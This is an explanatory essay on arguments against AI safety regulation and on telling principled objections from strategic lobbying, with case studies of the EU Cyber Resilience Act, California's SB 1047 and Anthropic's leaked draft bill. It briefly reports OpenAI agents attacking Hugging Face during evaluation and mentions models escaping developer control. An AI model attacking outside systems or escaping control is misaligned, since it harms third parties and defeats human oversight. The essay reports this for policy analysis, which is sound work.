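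Losses may also be small because a protection works. Herley found no evidence that a browser's warning about a faulty certificate, the file used to verify a website's identity, had ever saved anyone. But he also noted that phishers avoided certificates rather than risk triggering the warning, so the warning may have prevented attacks that nobody recorded. Comparing people who follow a piece of advice with similar people who ignore it would help settle the matter. If the followers' losses were lower by more than the cost of following the advice, Herley's objection to it would fail. He complained that such data hardly existed.

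Data are even scarcer for AI catastrophes, because there are no past ones from which to calculate the probability. If a disaster costing $10 trillion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a measure that reduces the risk by a tenth is worth up to $10 billion a year. If the chance is 0.001 percent, the same measure is worth up to $10 million a year.

### Learning safety by using the product

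Another objection is that developers can't find most dangers before release, so a delay also postpones the discovery of whatever they missed. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's risks are hard to establish in advance. In O'Reilly's *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, Narayanan says that early users of a technology work out its risks along with its uses.

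Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the point with two AI systems. AlphaZero could generate the situations it would face by playing chess against itself, and in three hours it became better at the game than any human. Waymo has to discover what happens in traffic, so its self-driving cars, in development for 20 years, have needed painstaking road trials.

In *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026), Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, opposes slowing frontier AI development. According to Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), he recommends starting with work where feedback is fast and building in controls before expanding.

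Kumar's advice suggests a reply to the objection, which is that developers can learn from use without releasing a product everywhere at once. If a flaw harms someone once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 100,000 uses should reveal about ten cases. A release that led to 100 million uses would reveal the same flaw but harm about 10,000 people. Some failures appear before any release. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes agents that were still under evaluation when they attacked.

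The objection is strongest if the serious problems appear only in wide public use and the first failures are survivable. It would fail if limited trials found nearly all of those problems, or if people still couldn't tell what harm a product had done after years of public use.

### The people who wait

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that if AI is slowed, people will die whom it could have saved. Suppose AI eventually produces treatments that save a million people a year. If a six-month pause makes every treatment six months late, 500,000 more people die. Nobody could identify them, so the deaths caused by delay can be as hard to see as the harm that safety work prevents.

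Whether such a pause is worthwhile depends on the size of the disaster it makes less likely. If the disaster would kill a million people, the pause has to cut its probability by 50 percentage points to save as many lives as it costs. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, a cut of less than 0.01 percentage points is enough. The objection is therefore strong against long delays that prevent ordinary accidents but weak against a delay that reduces the risk of extinction even slightly.

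The figure of 500,000 deaths also assumes that a later model means later treatment. New drugs still have to go through trials, and hospitals have to adopt them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Persuasion that bottlenecks stand between AI's abilities and its effects, good and bad, and that those effects will take decades. Wade (2026), in *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need*, thinks most companies are nowhere near exhausting the technology they already have. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* points out that AI companies are claiming solutions to hundreds of open mathematical questions while the writer's bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a transfer.

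A pause might even free some computing power for medicine. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower* suggests that idle data centres could run drug discovery and genetic sequencing.

Slowing the spread of existing AI would do more harm than slowing the development of frontier models. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute, told CNA in *'Neither feasible nor desirable'* that for most of India's workforce "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". But a limit on new frontier models would let Indian farms and clinics adopt the current ones, though they would wait longer for better ones.

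Criminals face fewer bottlenecks than hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adapt. A short pause might therefore delay attacks more than cures. Andreessen's case would be much stronger if new models quickly led to treatments that older models had failed to find, and much weaker if clinical trials determined when each treatment became available, whichever model found it.

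### Resilience instead of restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will be as transformative as electricity and that people will misuse it. They object that calls for restraint wrongly locate the danger in the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send it. Email filters and browser protections can stop the thief whichever model he used, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm.

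Kapoor and Narayanan think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies is more brittle. Many products would depend on the same models, and one flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows. A single theft of a model's weights could also defeat the policy. Models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government would need growing control over what people may publish to keep dangerous abilities scarce. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software similarly, but courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

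Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a disastrous aim that nobody intended, a *speculative* risk. They mean that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. But forecasters of AI risk have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help whoever is right about the risk, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

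The journalist Derek Thompson replied that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it gains abilities that even its developers don't expect. He thought this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. This unpredictability also makes resilience harder, since defenders can't easily prepare for an attack that nobody has foreseen.

Resilience is also long-term work, and governments postpone it too. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little of it, because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides could therefore agree to delay a release by a few months if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

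Narayanan and Kapoor expect a dangerously misaligned system to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did fail during testing, but by then they could already attack Hugging Face.

Much of the dispute is now about whether AI will speed up its own development so much that defenders cannot keep pace. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the evidence. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each gain takes more resources than the last. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists one from August 2026 that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

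METR used Anthropic's internal data and reached a different conclusion, guessing that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration in the company's progress. Outsiders cannot check the data, and METR relied on the company's own measure of capability. The case for relying on resilience alone would fail if independent measurements showed new methods of attack arriving faster than hospitals could install defences. Evidence that progress was steady and that defenders were repairing flaws as quickly as attackers found them would support it.

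### Costs that only large firms can bear

In 2023 Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founder of the AI developer Mistral, warned that the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act "could kill Mistral", according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). Mistral had raised €105 million that June. If a law cost every developer €5 million a year, the annual cost would equal nearly 5 percent of what Mistral raised, but only 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company that earned €50 billion.

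Open-source developers may earn nothing from a model, and they can't monitor its use or withdraw it once other people have downloaded it. A law that required them to do either would in effect ban open release. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make AI less safe, because fewer outside researchers could examine the models and more products would share the same flaws.

Lawmakers can respond by exempting small developers, as California did when it limited its frontier law to large ones. For frontier developers, compliance is also a minor barrier compared with the cost of computing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. A €5 million audit would hardly change who can compete with them.

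Rules can even bring newcomers into a market. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that small drone use grew rapidly after American regulators set clear requirements in 2016. Before that, businesses did not know what the law allowed.

Exemptions become harder to design as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a law covers models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year. A dangerous model that costs $200 million to train today will cost $50 million in two years, and the law will no longer cover it. If lawmakers lower the threshold to cover that model, the law will also cover small developers and open-source projects. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous the cheaper models will become.

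If O's argument is right, developers will leave the market or stop publishing models after such a law takes effect, and more will do so in places with strict laws than in similar places without them. This prediction would be wrong if developers kept entering the market and releasing open models at the same rate. Even if it were right, lawmakers would have to weigh the loss of competitors against the danger of a race, and the race models give conflicting results on whether extra competitors make AI less safe.

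### Restraint by one side

Fudenberg and Koh name Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the argument that should appeal to people worried about safety. In 2024 he wrote that the United States needed a comfortable lead over China partly so that it could use some of that lead on safety. A careful developer that gives up its lead loses the chance to slow down later, when the danger may be greater.

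NDTV's *The AI Revolution* extends the argument to armies. AI already shortens the time between detecting a threat and responding to it, so a country that slowed down alone could put itself at a military disadvantage.

One reply is that this objection applies only to slowing down alone, so it supports a common rule. But a common rule may be out of reach, and then each developer has to decide how much a lead is worth. Mint suggests that the first company to build a self-improving model might gain only a month or two before others caught up or overtook it. If so, the leader would lose less by holding back, but its restraint would also do less for everyone else, because a rival would soon build whatever it had held back.

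Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition will lead countries to use AI carelessly, because most accidents would hurt their own citizens. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Their comparison excludes military AI and cyberattacks, which harm an enemy instead, so it addresses only part of NDTV's point.

Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the careful developer's rivals are less careful and gain from it. Evidence that rivals slow down in response to the careful developer would count against it. So would evidence that careless firms lose customers or their licence to operate.

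#### Two markets

Both kinds of evidence exist in other markets that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their comparison is also relevant to whether companies learn to make products safer from seeing them in use.

| | Self-driving cars | Social media feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell what caused a harm? | Usually, soon after a crash | Researchers still disagree after years of use |
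| Does use teach safety? | Largely yes, through road trials | Much less, because the lessons are in dispute |
| Does restraint hand the lead to careless rivals? | Largely no. Waymo was cautious and leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit | Largely yes. TikTok pushed competitors to rely more on recommendations |

The objections based on learning and on rivals each apply in only one of these two markets. When a crash quickly reveals a fault, engineers can learn from it, but regulators and customers can also punish the company. When nobody can agree on the harm, a careless company keeps its customers, but engineers learn little.

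Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped Waymo succeed, but they base this on only a handful of companies, and they think it is too early to say how much Tesla's more aggressive approach will hurt it. Regulators' power to revoke licences also contributed to Waymo's success. Markets can change too. In the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety.

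Both objections could still apply to the same AI product if its developer learned from private usage records that customers and regulators never saw. A company might discover from millions of conversations that its model gives some users dangerous advice, while its rivals ignore the same problem and lose no business. Publishing such records would let others learn from them and make careless companies lose more money.

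### Harms that are already happening

Some critics of AI companies object to safety work because they think warnings of future catastrophe draw attention away from people AI is hurting now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued this in 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to concentrate on harms such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic risks.

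The British government's AI Safety Institute seems to fit the complaint, but governments were also retreating from catastrophic risks at about the same time. Kraus reports that Britain promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, but that in 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias. The G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct in 2023 that covered biological threats and self-replicating AI, yet its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". If work on catastrophic risks had simply displaced work on bias, attention to catastrophe should have grown as attention to bias shrank.

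In three online experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about catastrophe made participants worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. But the experiments measured worry rather than funding, and a laboratory with ten researchers has to choose what they study. The earlier count of company papers, which showed a growing focus on alignment and testing and less attention to bias, is consistent with displacement inside companies. To establish displacement, researchers would need to show that budgets or staff moved from one kind of work to the other. If both kinds grew together, the objection would be much weaker.

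Some measures serve both purposes. Outside researchers with access to a model can look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, and an incident-reporting system can record both. Open release is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available so that a few companies do not control them, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

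## How to tell principled objections from strategic opposition

Many people who object to a safety rule would lose money if it passed, but they may still be right. Their motive is a reason to give less weight to claims that outsiders can't check. If a company claims that a proposed audit would delay its next model by six months, only its own engineers know whether that is true, so lawmakers should trust the claim less if the company would profit from exaggerating. But if the company complains that the audit repeats one it already pays for, anyone can compare the two audits and find out, whatever the company's motive.

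A *principled objection* is an argument against a safety measure that someone would still make if they had no personal stake in the matter. For example, an engineer might oppose a 24-hour deadline for security patches because rushed patches can crash hospital equipment, and would still oppose it after selling her shares in the equipment's maker. *Strategic opposition* is resistance to a safety measure because resisting serves the opponent's interest, whatever reasons they give in public. A lobbyist might make the same argument about hospitals but drop it once the law exempted his client.

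### Belief and interest

Many real cases are mixed, because people tend to believe what suits them. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described an experiment in which participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in the same lawsuit over a road accident. Everyone read the same evidence and could earn a bonus by correctly guessing what a judge had awarded, so they had no reason to lie. The plaintiffs' guesses were still about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants'. The gap was much smaller when participants learned their roles only after reading the evidence. An executive at an AI company may likewise sincerely believe that what is good for the company is good for everyone.

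An alliance can also include both sincere and self-interested people. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle (1983) recalled going to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected businesses to want the costly ones removed, but some business representatives were afraid he would succeed in removing them. He concluded that companies often want regulation to protect them from competition, and that a well-designed rule can do this while seeming to serve only the public. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers because the laws shut down their legal competitors.

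The bootleggers' support doesn't weaken the Baptists' argument, but it may affect the details of the law. A bootlegger wants the bars closed but doesn't want people to stop drinking, so he would resist a clause that punished illegal sales. An ally's motives can be easier to judge from the clauses he tries to weaken than from the cause he supports.

A bootlegger can also choose which moral argument to borrow. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later working paper on Yandle's theory, finds that the moral arguments that succeed can vary greatly between administrations. A company might therefore talk about catastrophe to one administration and competition with China to another while wanting the same rule from both.

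Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in 2023, calling chief executives who would profit from regulation the bootleggers. But people can also profit when there is no rule. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that regulation might burden, so his argument deserves the same scrutiny as the chief executives' arguments.

### Six tests

Nobody can observe what an objector would believe if they had no stake in the outcome, so outsiders have to judge by behaviour. The table lists six questions they can ask and how each can mislead.

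| Question | How a strategic objector can pass | Why a principled objector might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do they name the clause they object to and offer an alternative? | They propose a narrow-sounding amendment that removes most of the rule's effect | They have no lawyers |
| Does the objection end once lawmakers meet it? | They list every possible objection at the start, so that one always remains | They find a real problem in the new text |
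| Do they tell investors, regulators and the public the same thing? | They keep all their statements vague, or let a trade association make the awkward ones | Each audience asks about something different |
| Does the position cost them anything? | They support a costly rule that cannot pass, or one that costs rivals more | The right policy happens to be profitable |
| Do they hold rivals to the same standard of evidence as themselves? | They choose a standard that they already meet | They know more about their own products |
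| Do they disclose their funding? | They name a friendly-sounding group but not the companies behind it | Their donors fear retaliation |

A company fails the test about evidence if, for example, it demands proof of harm before anyone restricts its own model but wants a foreign rival's model banned on suspicion. Cost is probably the hardest of the six to fake, as long as the company has already paid it, since a promise to accept a strict law costs nothing until the law passes.

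OpenAI's early lobbying shows why it helps to compare statements made to different audiences. Sam Altman called publicly for AI regulation in 2023. TIME then reported that OpenAI had privately argued to European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, one of its early models, was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. A company can want regulation and oppose a particular rule without contradicting itself, but someone who heard only Altman's speeches would not have known which rules OpenAI was resisting.

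Funding records can reveal changes a company never announces. In October 2026, a reporter found that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its political campaign on AI before the midterm elections, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### How much a test can tell us

A financial interest in a rule is weak evidence that someone's objection to it is strategic. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 strategic objectors and 100 principled ones. Ninety of the strategic objectors have a financial interest in the rule, but so do 80 of the principled ones, because people who understand a rule well often work in the industry it covers. Of the 170 objectors with an interest, 90 are strategic, so learning that an objector has a financial interest raises the probability that they are strategic only from 50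 to 53 percent.

Now suppose lawmakers meet everyone's objection, and 60 of the strategic objectors but only 15 of the principled ones raise a new one. Of those 75 people, 60 are strategic, so the probability that someone who raises a new objection is strategic rises to 80 percent. Of the 125 who accept the amendment, 40 are strategic, or 32 percent.

The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (share of strategic objectors with the sign / share of principled objectors with it).

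Strategic objectors are 1.125 times as likely as principled objectors to have a financial interest, and 4 times as likely to shift their objections. A sign that nearly all strategic objectors show is of little use if nearly all principled objectors show it too.

The result also depends on the starting odds, so two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the objector. Someone who initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an objector is strategic will move to 50 percent after seeing the objection shift, while someone who starts at 80 percent will move to 94 percent.

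Strategic objectors can also learn which behaviour gives them away and avoid it. If only 20 of the 100 strategic objectors shifted their objection, the probability that an objector is strategic would rise only to 57 percent after a shift and fall only to 48 percent after they accepted the amendment.

Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a company shifts its objection and also tells investors something different, and each sign has a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, two independent signs would raise the odds that the company is strategic to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if a new head of policy changed both statements on the same day, the second sign adds little, and the probability should stay near 80 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for real objectors, and even a 94 percent chance that an objector is strategic does not show whether the objection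 is correct.

### Open-source foundations and the Cyber Resilience Act

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, open-source developers feared it would make them responsible for other companies' products. Open-source licences let anyone use and change the code, and manufacturers often build it into their products without paying. The licences normally disclaim liability, so the manufacturer takes on the risk.

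In April 2023, 13 organisations that oversee or represent open-source software sent European lawmakers the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They shared the Act's aim of improving security but warned that the draft would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development. They pointed out that lawmakers had not consulted them in depth, even though open source made up more than 70 percent of the software in European digital products. They asked for that consultation and for a law that recognised how open source differs from other software, but they did not name a clause or suggest new wording.

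The letter alone would fail the first test, but the foundations' objection was more specific. ADTmag's *CRA Bad for EU and Open Source* (2023) quotes the complaint that the draft would impose "non-avoidable liability obligations" on people who produce free software. By September, the campaigners had also suggested improvements. In a second letter, signed by the Eclipse Foundation (2023), they argued that the draft would leave small European companies with fewer open-source projects to use and give large corporations more control over the rest.

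The draft exempted free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it treated charging for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity, which left some projects unsure whether it covered them. An exemption that was too broad, however, would let a company sell a product and avoid responsibility for it by publishing its code.

The final Act, adopted in October 2024, covers open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. It gives foundations that support such software lighter duties as "open-source software stewards". These stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some security problems, but regulators cannot fine them. After lawmakers agreed on these terms, Eclipse and several other foundations began working together on security standards to help people comply with the Act.

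This record suggests the objection was principled. The foundations had an interest in avoiding liability, and some have large technology companies as members. But they accepted new duties and a law that still binds manufacturers, including any among their members. If they had opposed the Act mainly to protect those members, they would have had good reason to keep fighting it.

### California's SB 1047

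The record is less clear for SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it targeted the most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

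#### The threat of jail

Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was a leading opponent of the bill. a16z (2024) told Wiener in a letter that his intentions were laudable but the bill would hinder investment, weaken American leadership and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The firm also launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

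The sharpest dispute was about penalties. An early version of the bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with it. In an article introducing a podcast, a16z warned that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the planned regulator could go to jail. Founders went much further in a letter organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called the claim about jail "categorically false".

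Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath or its equivalent. A developer who lied to the regulator might have committed it, but one who honestly misjudged how criminals would use a model would not have. So the founders' claim was wrong, while a16z's was defensible if "misrepresenting" meant lying. GovTech reported that Wiener then agreed to remove the perjury provision, which opponents had used to attack the bill.

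The jail claim was false, as anyone could have found by reading the bill. That is a good reason to be wary of Y Combinator's predictions, which nobody could check. It doesn't prove that the founders were lying, because some may have signed the letter without reading the bill.

Removing the perjury provision did not end the opposition. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, dismissed that month's amendments as window dressing. But the firm had raised other objections from the start, so its continued opposition isn't clear evidence that it shifted its argument. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still objected to its "underlying construct", an objection that improving the bill's details would not resolve.

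#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It asked them to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing safety rules before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In August, Wiener narrowed the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm and dropped a planned new agency. He said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

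Anthropic then moved to cautious support, as Campus Technology reported in *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) was still concerned that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred, that developers would have too little time to report incidents, and that the whistleblower protections were too broad.

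Anthropic did well on the first two tests, since it named provisions, proposed alternatives and softened its position when lawmakers adopted some of them. But the amendments also made the law less demanding for Anthropic. Liability works least well against the largest disasters, which the bill was meant to prevent. Anthropic responded that detailed rules were too inflexible while developers were still learning which precautions worked. The letters don't show whether the company wanted a workable law or a weak one.

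In 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53, the disclosure law now in force in California, and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill. This fits its objections from 2024. But SB 53 also requires much less of developers, so the endorsement doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted a demanding law whose details it liked.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 after the August amendments and argued that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier AI. In *Lies and deception*, a critical account of the campaign against the bill, Lovely objects that OpenAI made few arguments about the bill itself and cited opposition from Representative Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress. Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions.

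National rules were a real alternative, and people with no stake in AI also prefer them to a patchwork of state laws. But OpenAI risked little by asking for a federal law when Congress was not close to passing one. OpenAI did worse than Anthropic on the first test, but that is not enough to establish its motive.

### The calls for mandatory testing in 2026

Two years later, critics were accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting too much regulation. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and independent assessments. Three days later, Dario Amodei called for pacing, and in November he proposed a law requiring testing.

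Since 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes him calling testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expects models to wait for approval while China gets ahead.

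Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, made a related charge in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). He thinks the leading companies are building a "moat" by presenting themselves to investors and suppliers as the safest choice, which makes it harder for smaller rivals to grow. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

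Both companies' proposals would spare small competitors. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI wanted the rules to apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models and did not want them used to restrict open models.

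These limits weaken the charge that the companies want to keep start-ups out, but don't refute it. A well-funded newcomer could spend $1 billion on research before it had any customers, and it would face the same tests as Anthropic without any revenue to pay for them.

#### OpenAI's change of position

In September 2026, OpenAI also endorsed four California bills on AI, some of which it had lobbied against. It said it had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI was now supporting state rules even though Congress still had not passed a national law, which was a reason it had given for opposing them in 2024.

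The change could be an honest response to new evidence, since OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. But OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and Rolfes thought AI companies' calls for caution were meant to please investors before their listings and the midterm elections.

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. Newsom signed two of the four on the day OpenAI announced its support, too late for that support to make much difference to them. OpenAI gave up more by pausing training, but the pause followed its own safety incident, so it had other reasons to stop. There isn't enough evidence to tell why OpenAI changed its position.

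#### What Anthropic asked for in private

The evidence about Anthropic is better because Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting data-centre development in California. The leaked draft is more informative than spending totals, which measure how much a company lobbied but not what its lobbyists wanted.

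Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds match those in California's AI laws.

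The table compares the draft with the principles that Amodei published on 30 November, as UA.News describes them.

| Issue | Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Outside evaluators who register with the government but certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed independent organisations |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The regulator |
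| State laws | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law is a "floor, not a ceiling" |

Some safety advocates were furious about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the leading House proposal. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, warned that without licensing standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider the harm to a developer from blocking its model, but not the harm to the public from failing to block it.

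Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. He said it aimed to let courts act quickly in an emergency while guarding against abuse of a substantial power. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and to work on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, and thought that offering such weak terms as a starting point in September was itself a bad sign.

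#### A moat or a shield

The leaked draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted regulation to keep rivals out. Anthropic proposed cheap tests and rules that would make it hard for the government to block anyone, whereas a company trying to exclude rivals would ask for expensive tests, strict licences and a regulator that could easily delay a newcomer's model. Anthropic's terms would protect it more from the government than from competitors. They resemble what a bootlegger would want, which is a ban on Sunday sales with weak penalties for breaking it.

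Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that companies would use their influence to prevent regulation, weaken it or make it favour some goals over others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a way for companies to influence policy. The interviews don't measure how often companies succeed.

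Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, sees agenda-setting in the warnings of 2026. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is himself very worried about catastrophe, told the same reporter that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. He thinks the companies want too little regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge.

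There is also a principled case for the shield. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than it should have been. He suggested that someone who took safety seriously might still limit the power to shut down models if they did not trust the president to use it responsibly. That fear had some basis, since the government had already acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 in an ad hoc way, as Mowshowitz himself notes. The draft also went further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as evaluators' access to information.

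The draft therefore shows only that Anthropic was willing in private to start from a weaker law than Amodei later called for in public, and that the difference favoured the company. It doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting its profits, feared an abusive government or was guessing what Congress would accept. Amodei's stronger proposals came six weeks after the leak, so they may reflect a change of mind, the revisions that Cimino had promised or an attempt to repair the company's reputation.

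The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are wary of the industry. This is a fair point about Amodei's essays, but Anthropic circulated its bill confidentially, and public debate about it began only because someone leaked the bill.

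#### Testing the accusers

Sacks should face the same tests as the companies he accuses. He is a venture capitalist in an industry that regulation would affect, but a financial interest is weak evidence of strategic opposition, as the example with invented numbers showed. In May 2025, he said that fears of superintelligence and mass unemployment were legitimate but that companies were hyping them beyond the evidence. In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, he warned about queues and China. The first statement was about the danger and the second was about a proposed remedy, so the difference between them doesn't show that his objection shifted.

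His prediction of long queues can be checked without knowing his motives. If Congress required testing, the regulator could publish how long each model waited and whether newcomers waited longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Longer waits for newcomers would support his complaint about incumbents, even if Anthropic had asked for the law in good faith.

A company can be honest about a danger and still be a poor judge of how much its own work should slow down, so sincerity does not settle who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares.

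Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei can oppose such a ban and still sincerely support a weaker law. A better test of his sincerity will come when the new Congress starts work in January and Anthropic's lobbyists propose amendments. If they press for licensed evaluators and a regulator able to block models, even when lawmakers would settle for less, their private lobbying will match Amodei's public position.
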